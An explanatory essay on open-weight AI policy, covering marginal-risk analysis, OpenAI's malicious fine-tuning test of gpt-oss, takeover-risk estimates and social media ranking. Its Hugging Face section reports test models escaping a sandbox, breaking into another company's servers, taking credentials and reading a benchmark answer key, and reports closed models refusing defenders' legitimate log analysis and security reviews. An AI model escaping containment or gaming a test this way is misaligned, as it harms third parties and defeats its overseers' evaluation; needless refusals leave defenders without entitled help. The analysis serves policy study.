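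Ben Brooks argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that keeping the best models behind paywalls could lead to "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an analysis that Howard cites, argue that if licensing left only a few companies able to build leading models, a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it, and those companies would decide what speech is acceptable.

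Competition is the least disputed benefit of open weights. Nvidia argues in its letter that they let a business use a cheap specialised model for most jobs and pay frontier prices only when it has to. Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". The difficulty is paying for training. As Artzi notes, open-source software relies on engineers who donate their time, whereas training a model also takes costly hardware and electricity. If open developers have built their models by distilling closed ones, they depend on the spending of the companies they compete with. The extent of that dependence is unclear. Tom Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubts that distillation explains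 how well Kimi K3 performs.

Artzi, a professor at Cornell, also calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. Hospitals and banks gain privacy by running a model themselves.

The most contested claim for open release is that it helps defenders. In its letter, Nvidia accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable capabilities. Dario Amodei, replying on Anthropic's website, accepts the letter's points about competition and customer control but not this one. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He fears, for example, that an attacker could quickly weaponise a virus, while developing and delivering a vaccine would take years. The advocates' best evidence comes from computer security, where defenders may do better because a company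 can fix a flaw within hours of finding it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving them ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that each require writing working attack code for a real software flaw. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the usual filters to measure their full ability. The test machines had no direct internet connection, only a proxy program that fetched software packages.

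The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the internet. They then looked for ExploitGym's answers on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models. They attacked from a server that a customer of another company, Modal, had left unsecured, and exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes datasets. One let them read files on Hugging Face's server, including passwords and keys, and the other let them run their own code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they gained administrator control over parts of the internal systems and read the benchmark's answer key.

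*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Bruce Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the models opened was five datasets that seemed to contain the benchmark's challenges and solutions.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. To work out what the intruder had done, staff first sent the logs to frontier models through commercial APIs, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The logs contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and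 Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. It reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

Ng stressed that a closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had refused to help the victim, and an open one had helped. That account is accurate, although Hugging Face credits the open model, GLM-5.2, with explaining the attack, not with catching it. Hugging Face was also more cautious than its supporters, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

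GLM-5.2 was useful partly because its safeguards were weak, as CAISI had found. A model that will handle attack code helps both investigators and attackers. Uren, who opposes a ban on foreign open models, expects them to be capable of an attack like this one soon. Uren also thinks OpenAI's accident previews what people will do with these models once someone removes the safeguards.

The breach strengthens the argument about company control. OpenAI owned the models, the test machines and the logs, but did not know that its models had broken into another company. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to ask it to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that it was dealing with the breach Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

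This is also a problem for Howard, who wanted governments to regulate the use of models but not their development. He argued that a model can't do harm until somebody uses it, but these models did harm in a developer's own test. Howard could answer that testing is a use, but then the rules on use would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory.

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the "traces", a record of everything the models had done. Outsiders wanted this information most afterwards, and they could not have got it from published weights. Company control also had some value once OpenAI understood the problem, because OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype.

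### Would vetted access have been enough?

Some people propose giving vetted security teams a closed model that refuses fewer requests, which would meet defenders' needs without publishing any weights. OpenAI runs such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the breach. If Hugging Face had already belonged to a similar scheme, it could probably have used a closed model to read the logs.

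This is a good reply, but it has gaps. A company has to join before it needs help, and few companies know they are about to become victims. The logs also contained working credentials, which Hugging Face would have had to send to an outside provider. One of the likely providers was the source of the attack, though nobody knew it at the time.

Vetting every legitimate user would also be difficult. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes how Ng's team wanted to check the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent it had written. Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to carry out the full review, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Millions of programmers might reasonably want the same check. They could apply for access, but a provider that approved them all would also approve some attackers.

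Self-hosting also leaves people out. Few small firms could afford a server for GLM-5.2, and those that rent one have to trust a cloud company with their logs. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for people without such hardware.

The breach also only partly supports the claims about defenders in Nvidia's letter. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run privately and that would not refuse the work. GLM-5.2 could explain what the attacking models had done, even though it was weaker than they were. For this kind of defence, some good open models may be enough, even if developers withhold the best ones. Finding unknown flaws before an attacker does may well require stronger models.

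### Who profits from openness

Nvidia sells processors, so it gains when many organisations run their own models. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, which would make users of open models more important to Huang. Artzi similarly argues that Nvidia is safer with many customers, none big enough to build its own chips.

Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models and data. After the breach, Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences. Artzi thinks this looked like a gift to the company's own platform, and that a true open-source spirit would not have tied the computing power to it. Hugging Face is also a member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced a day after Delangue made his demands public, according to TechSpot.

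Meta could give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that releasing Llama doesn't undercut Meta's revenue "like it does for closed providers". His enthusiasm has varied. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. By August 2026, Meta was releasing new open-weight models, and Zuckerberg was complaining that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

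Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Within three days, however, Axios listed Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Closed developers have less obvious reasons to sign, but Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer, since the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

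## The case for judging each release by the risk it adds

Fraud, hacking and terrorism existed before language models, and a criminal who can't download one model can often use another. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to know how much its own release would add to the risk of these crimes. This added risk is called the release's marginal risk, and it can be very large.

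Judging a release by the risk it adds makes two common arguments look incomplete. Showing that a model will explain how to do something terrible isn't enough to justify withholding it, since a textbook might explain it too. The fact that criminals managed before AI doesn't by itself justify openness either, because a model may help them succeed more often.

### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to assess one kind of misuse at a time, such as spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent email written for a particular victim. Their method has six steps.

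1. **Threat.** Say who would attack, with what resources, and how. "A lone fraudster uses a model to imitate the victim's colleague" is specific enough to assess, and "cybercrime" isn't.
2. **Existing risk.** Find out how common such emails already are and what they cost.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already stops them, such as spam filters, warnings in the browser and criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Check whether open models change the outcome, for example because more emails get past the filters.
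5. **Ease of new defence.** Ask how well the filters could adapt, perhaps with help from the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the answer depends on, such as how fast models will improve or get cheaper.

People who warn about a model often stop after the first step and a demonstration. For example, they show that the model writes an excellent phishing email, but a filter may catch the email whether a person or a model wrote it.

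Kapoor and colleagues then chose seven studies, one for each kind of misuse that people often associate with open models, and found six of them incomplete. In his 2023 study of spear phishing, Hazell did not examine whether a model's emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser calculated how much a propagandist would save on writing disinformation, but left out the cost of running accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably larger. Gopal and colleagues, who studied pandemic viruses, did not compare a model's help with what anyone could find online. Seger and colleagues discussed malware in their 2023 paper without specifying the attackers or giving evidence that open models had contributed to any incident.

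The only complete study was by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Their baseline was that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of those images to Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights, and assessed possible defences and their weaknesses.

It is easy to read too much into this result. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, only that it can't show by itself that open models add risk. It also can't show that they are safe. Studies could be selected without comparing open models with anything, so some fell short of a standard they hadn't set out to meet. Several of the paper's many authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

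They also tried the method on two cases themselves. For image models that people use to make fake sexual pictures of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and few good defences. For models that search software for security flaws, they found little marginal risk. They knew of no attacker who had used an open model successfully in this way, and defenders had used automated search tools for years. But under step six they stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so anyone who wants to reuse their verdict knows to check that again. They wrote this in February 2024, two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

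Kapoor and colleagues admit that developers cannot use their method alone to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of openness and what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also covers only the dangers that somebody has already thought of. A developer who relied on it alone would reject any release that added any risk, however useful the model was.

### Putting numbers on it

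A simple formula shows what the six steps are trying to estimate:

expected yearly harm = N × a × q × L

N is the number of malicious actors, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss per success. The marginal risk is the result with the release minus the result without it.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 fraudsters each make two attempts a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. That gives 20 successes and $20 million of harm a year. If a newly released model raises the success rate to 1.5%, there are 30 successes and $30 million of harm, so the release adds $10 million a year.

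Suppose a rival's open model has already raised the rate to 1.45%. The same release then adds only $1 million. Or suppose no such model exists yet, but a rival will certainly publish an equally good one in four months. The release then brings the harm forward by a third of a year and adds about $3.3 million in total, instead of $10 million every year.

| What would happen without the release | q without it | q with it | Harm the release adds |
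|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable open model appears | 1% | 1.5% | $10 million a year |
| A rival's open model is already public | 1.45% | 1.5% | $1 million a year |
| A rival publishes an equal model in four months | 1%, then 1.5% | 1.5% | About $3.3 million, once |

Researchers who test models usually try to estimate the change in q, but a release can change the other terms too. If Saxe is right that logging keeps some attackers away from closed models, a capable open model should attract more of them. If N rose from 1,000 to 1,500 while q rose to 1.5%, yearly harm would be $45 million, $25 million of it from the release. Researchers who measured only the change in q would miss more than half of that increase.

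Even q is hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% by the usual statistical standard, an experimenter would need roughly 7,700 attempts with the model and 7,700 without it. Researchers won't run that many trial frauds, let alone trial attacks with a virus, so they mostly use proxies, such as exam questions and hacking puzzles, and guess how a higher score would translate into successful attacks.

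Very different dangers can also have the same expected value. Ten extra frauds of $1 million each and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster both come to $10 million. An insurer could cover the frauds from premiums, but someone deciding whether to risk the disaster might reasonably want a much larger margin of safety.

### Which baseline is right?

The baseline is the situation without the release. In the example, changing the baseline changed the answer tenfold, although the model and the criminals stayed the same. A developer who chooses the baseline can therefore strongly influence the answer.

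*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) sets a strict test for marginal risk. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, wrote the report on an October 2023 order from President Biden. It counts a risk as marginal only if publishing the weights is riskier than keeping the same kind of model closed, the model is riskier than search engines, other existing technology and smaller models, and future open models would add risk beyond that of the models already public.

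After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how long open models took to match closed ones, and prepare to act. It also acknowledged that, under this approach, proof of danger might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released. In July 2024 it wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did, but within a year OpenAI was treating one of its own models as able to help novices make biological weapons.

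Each of NTIA's three comparisons fits a different decision.

Comparing a model with search engines and textbooks shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk of misuse, which a government would want to know when deciding how much to spend on defences. But this comparison exaggerates the risk added by a single release, because an attacker without that model would use another one.

Comparing the open model with a closed one suits a developer choosing between publishing the weights and selling access through an API. The added risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, which Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking for granted. If attackers can easily get around the closed model's refusals, publishing the weights adds less risk. The comparison should include the attacks that monitoring prevents or cuts short, as well as the answers the two models give.

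Comparing a new model with existing open models gives the best estimate of what its release would change, because attackers can already download those models. This comparison also produces the lowest estimates of added risk, which makes it attractive to developers.

### How the baseline creeps upward

Suppose five developers each build a model that would raise the fraudsters' success rate by 0.1 percentage points. Each correctly calculates that its model would add $2 million a year in harm compared with the best one already out. If they all regard anything under $3 million as acceptable, all five will publish. The success rate will then go from 1% to 1.5% and the yearly harm will rise by $10 million, which none of them would have accepted from a single release.

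*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models available. With a post-AI baseline, each model can appear to add little risk even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper reviews developers' safety policies, finds them inconsistent about which baseline they mean, and recommends that developers state their baseline clearly.

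Developers can face the same problem before any model is published. Suppose two companies plan to release equally capable models in the same week. Each can honestly say that its own release adds almost nothing, because the other model will be out anyway, but together the two releases add the full $10 million.

Closed developers reason this way too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to their competitors' models. If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, these companies may decide to weaken their own. GovAI regards marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, but is concerned about using competitors' models as the baseline.

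But there is a good argument for the post-AI baseline. Once four of the five models are public, withholding the fifth prevents only $2 million of harm, and releasing it may bring far more than that in benefits. A developer who withholds it because of the $10 million total is taking responsibility for harm from the earlier releases, which it can't undo.

I think most people would accept, on reflection, that the baseline should depend on who is deciding. One developer controls only its own release, so it should measure the risk that release adds. A government, or a group of developers who agree on a common rule, can affect all five releases, so it should measure from a fixed date and limit the total. Once the total has passed that limit, stopping the sixth release will not bring the risk back down, and only better defences can.

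### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The best-documented attempt to judge an open release by the risk it added is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b. Other developers had usually reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk because an attacker can retrain it. OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release it, a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

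They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This attacker is richer than the criminal group in Zhang's taxonomy. The team trained one version to stop refusing, then further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because the model was far below the threshold.

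Removing the refusals was easy. The altered model refused almost nothing, and the training could achieve this without lowering the model's score on graduate-level science questions.

The remaining question was whether the model was capable enough to matter. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model is rated "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had just treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, but had judged an earlier closed model, o3, to be below that level. So o3 served as the comparison. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too.

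For biology, the team used a version of o3 that would answer anything, to stand in for an attacker who had got round its safeguards. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The results for the version trained in biology were:

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
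| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the expert score of 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Above the expert score of about 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Below the expert score of 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

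The model was better at writing about biology than at working out why an experiment had failed, which matters because novices' experiments would often fail. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1.

The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release. The team also set up five simulated computer networks, and no model carried out a complete attack on any of them unaided. The paper suggests that some succeeded with hints, but the model card says that none did.

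An attacker can try more than once. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed first.

The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking. OpenAI thought this was why training on hacking puzzles made so little difference. The reassuring result probably wouldn't last, because developers were working hard to fix these same weaknesses so they could sell better programming agents.

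### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, though Wallace and colleagues wrote that it might add a small amount of new biological capability. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

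The baseline changed during the study. The team first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Partway through, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. A release that might have looked like an advance at the start looked ordinary by the end, though the model had not changed. Wallace and colleagues urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to High without any single large step.

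The comparison with other open models was uneven, but in a way that strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. The team retrained gpt-oss and gave it a web browser in the main biology tests, but did neither for the three rivals. An attacker could have improved the rivals too, so gpt-oss probably added less risk than the scores suggest.

The "worst case" label is less well supported. The team used simple tools and fairly small sets of training data, and they accept that a better set-up might have got more out of the model. They also used exam questions as proxies for real attacks, and some of the hacking results had margins of error several points wide.

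### Objections to the decision

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) later published its own account, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

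The review was narrow. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which asked it to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. This is a serious gap because the decision depended entirely on the model being below High, and outsiders can't check what the thresholds were or whether OpenAI changed them after seeing the results.

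METR also points to a case the study left out. A biology company with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might heavily retrain gpt-oss for good purposes and then publish the result for anyone to use.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the release against a shifting baseline, using its internal framework and without external oversight. The claim about oversight is a bit too strong given the outside reviews, but the reviewers could only advise. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The baseline for the next developer therefore rose again, and this time nobody had published an estimate of how much.

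They want common standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, so that the decision to release a model no longer rests on each developer's judgment. Such standards would also deal with the creeping baseline if they refer to a fixed level of capability instead of whatever is already available.

The study makes a good case that gpt-oss added little risk in August 2025. It doesn't show that open releases in general add little risk, and its results don't cover the much stronger models of 2026. Its method should remain useful after those results are out of date. A developer who wants to know how attackers could misuse its weights has to retrain them as an attacker would and compare the result with what attackers already have.

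### Weighing deaths against safety research

Marginal risk covers only the harms of a release, not its benefits. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tried to put both on the same scale for models far more dangerous than gpt-oss, ones that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The essay appeared in June, soon after Anthropic said that it could not rule out such abilities in its closed model Claude Opus 4.

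Greenblatt guesses that releasing the weights of models like this would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks such releases would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points or a deadlier disease. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent people would try.

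In a reply to the essay, Vasco Grilo compared this figure with deaths from past epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023. At today's population that is 2.36 million deaths a year, so 100,000 more would be an increase of about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether that was too high or too low.

Greenblatt's baseline is a world in which nobody releases such weights and closed models have good safeguards. That is the right comparison for a policy covering all developers, but a single company that publishes after its rivals would add much less risk. The added risk would also be smaller if closed models had poor safeguards, and Greenblatt suspected that some closed models then on sale might already give substantial help with misuse.

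At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large, and concludes that the releases would do more harm than good if only these costs and benefits are counted.

The larger danger of AI takeover changes Greenblatt's verdict. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights allow safety research outside the big companies, which might help prevent this, and releases also show the public what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from biological weapons.

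The essay doesn't calculate how large the benefit would have to be, but its numbers are enough for a rough estimate. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of releases that killed 100,000 people would break even if it reduced those expected deaths by one part in 16,000, which seems a low bar. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity instead, the releases would have to reduce the danger by about 1.2%, which is much harder to believe.

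Greenblatt also accepts that open weights could help people outside the big companies build more powerful AI, which could make a takeover more likely. If the net effect were to raise the danger by one part in 16,000, rather than lower it by that much, the releases would lead to twice as many deaths instead of breaking even. Nobody can estimate the effect of open weights on takeover risk that precisely, or even be sure whether they raise or lower it. So the calculation mainly shows how much a person's view of takeover can outweigh everything else, and it gives little reason to be confident that publishing would be worth it.

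Greenblatt draws a cautious conclusion from it. The essay describes such releases as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and does not recommend campaigning for them. It also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against the releases, partly because a fight with supporters of open models would be politically damaging. Greenblatt would rather press companies to test their models properly, keep their safety promises and be honest about the dangers.

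Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research considerably, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Models that help experts develop new biological weapons would probably also make releasing weights harmful overall.

Other measures could reduce the risk in the meantime. Greenblatt thinks removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though an attacker could train the knowledge back in. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the danger from amateurs. The benefits of publishing weights also depend on what closed developers do. Greenblatt writes that the case for publishing would be substantially weaker if they gave outside safety researchers much deeper access to their models.

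## How social media ranking algorithms work and what harm they did

The comparison with social media could help either side of the argument over open weights, or neither. That depends on how the platforms' ranking algorithms worked, how much harm they did, and which features of the platforms caused it.

Platforms rank posts because people follow more accounts than they can keep up with. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Early feeds put the newest posts first. Almost every large platform now ranks posts by how likely a user is predicted to engage with them, as Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Companies care about revenue and whether users come back, but they can't measure either for a single post, so they rank by engagement, which they can measure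 for each post.

### How a feed gets its order

A typical system goes through five steps when a user opens the app:

1. A fast, rough filter cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates.
2. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on, judging by how similar users reacted to similar posts.
3. The system multiplies each probability by the number of points that the company has assigned to that reaction.
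4. It adds up the results to get the post's score for this user.
5. It sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed.

Engineers usually call the points "weights", but people choose them by hand, whereas a language model learns its weights in training.

Facebook introduced the best-known set of points in January 2018 to reward what it called "meaningful social interactions". The points became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of internal documents. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, which meant one of about five words or more, was worth 30. Until 2020, even a comment that just said "yes" counted as much as 15 likes, according to Merrill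 and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook used the points to measure whether the 2018 change was working. Narayanan inferred from the documents that the ranking formula also multiplied them by predicted probabilities.

Suppose a user could see either of two posts, one calm and one that makes people angry. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Calm post | Angering post |
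|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 0% | 3% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 3% |
| Score if comments are short (15 points) | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Score if comments are longer (30 points) | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Score if every reaction earned 1 point | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With short comments, the calm post scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25. The angering post scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 5 + 0.03 × 15 = 0.64, so the user sees it first. If every reaction had the same weight, the calm post would narrowly win. This could happen without anyone at Facebook wanting angry posts, because the company gave comments extra weight and people who are arguing write a lot of them.

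Newspapers emphasized the five points for an "angry" emoji, but these probably mattered less than the points for comments. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook gave the same five points to all five new emojis, including "love". Anger was the rarest of them, with 429 million clicks a week in 2020, against 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. In the example, cutting the emoji points to zero would lower the angering post's score only to 0.49, and it would still rank first. For the calm post to rank first, a comment would also have to be worth less than 3 points.

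Facebook also multiplied the total by a number for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. At 0.3, the angering post would score 0.19 and rank below a calm post from a friend, which is roughly what the company said it wanted. But friends also reshare strangers' posts, and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook's researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Another part of the algorithm, "downstream MSI", made this worse by raising a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again.

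### Were these algorithms simple?

The scoring rule was simple enough to work out by hand, but by 2018 at the latest, the predictions that went into it were too complex for that. In 2010 Facebook used a formula called EdgeRank, which combined how close the user was to the poster, the type of post and its age. Engineers set all of it manually. Within a few years Facebook had replaced it with machine-learning models, which it said could draw on more than 10,000 signals. Narayanan estimates that TikTok may hold around a quadrillion records of what its users watched and skipped.

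Yet these models predicted individual behaviour badly. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The models are better at finding posts that will do well with a large crowd. Whatever harm the algorithms did, it can't have required highly accurate predictions about individuals.

The newest ranking systems borrow from language models. X, formerly Twitter, describes its ranker as a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly. In August 2026 X published the production code and the points for user actions, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A like earns 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the link to send to somebody 20. X subtracts 43.2 for pressing "Not interested" and 234 for reporting the post. The ranker also multiplies each number by the predicted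 probability of that action, and X explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

So a much more advanced model feeds the same kind of sum. With X's points and no emoji reactions, the calm post in the example scores 0.10 and the angering one 0.17. The penalties can reverse that order. The two posts would tie if the angering one had about a one in 600 chance of making this user press "Not interested" and the calm one had none. When Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed its large penalty for negative feedback, because users could teach the system what they didn't want. The points may not last, because Musk announced changes in October 2026 meant to make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just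 changed X's algorithm*.

"Simple" therefore describes EdgeRank well, Facebook's 2018 system partly and X's current ranker hardly at all. The comparison with language models loses little without the word, because it depends only on ranking algorithms lacking the general abilities of a frontier model, which is true of all three. A system that predicts clicks can't write an exploit or advise someone on growing a virus, however many records it has learned from.

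### What Facebook's staff found

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new points system rewarded divisive posts. One of BuzzFeed's biggest successes was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher checked and found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative.

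Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%, and Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties that run negative campaigns have a reason to blame Facebook, which weakens this evidence. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, but the clashes could explain much of that increase.

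Facebook replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the algorithm for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the smaller claim by the company's own researchers that the points system rewarded people for being unpleasant.

The better evidence comes from September 2020, when Facebook set the value of the angry emoji to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Staff had circulated a proposal in July 2019 to cut the value of several emojis, so for more than a year the company kept a setting that made its product worse and apparently earned it nothing.

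Other fixes did conflict with Facebook's engagement goals. In spring 2020, Facebook removed the downstream boost for political and health posts, which reduced the spread of false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change, she wrote that Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact". Engineers also trained a model to recognise posts that users thought were "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. People then opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker version.

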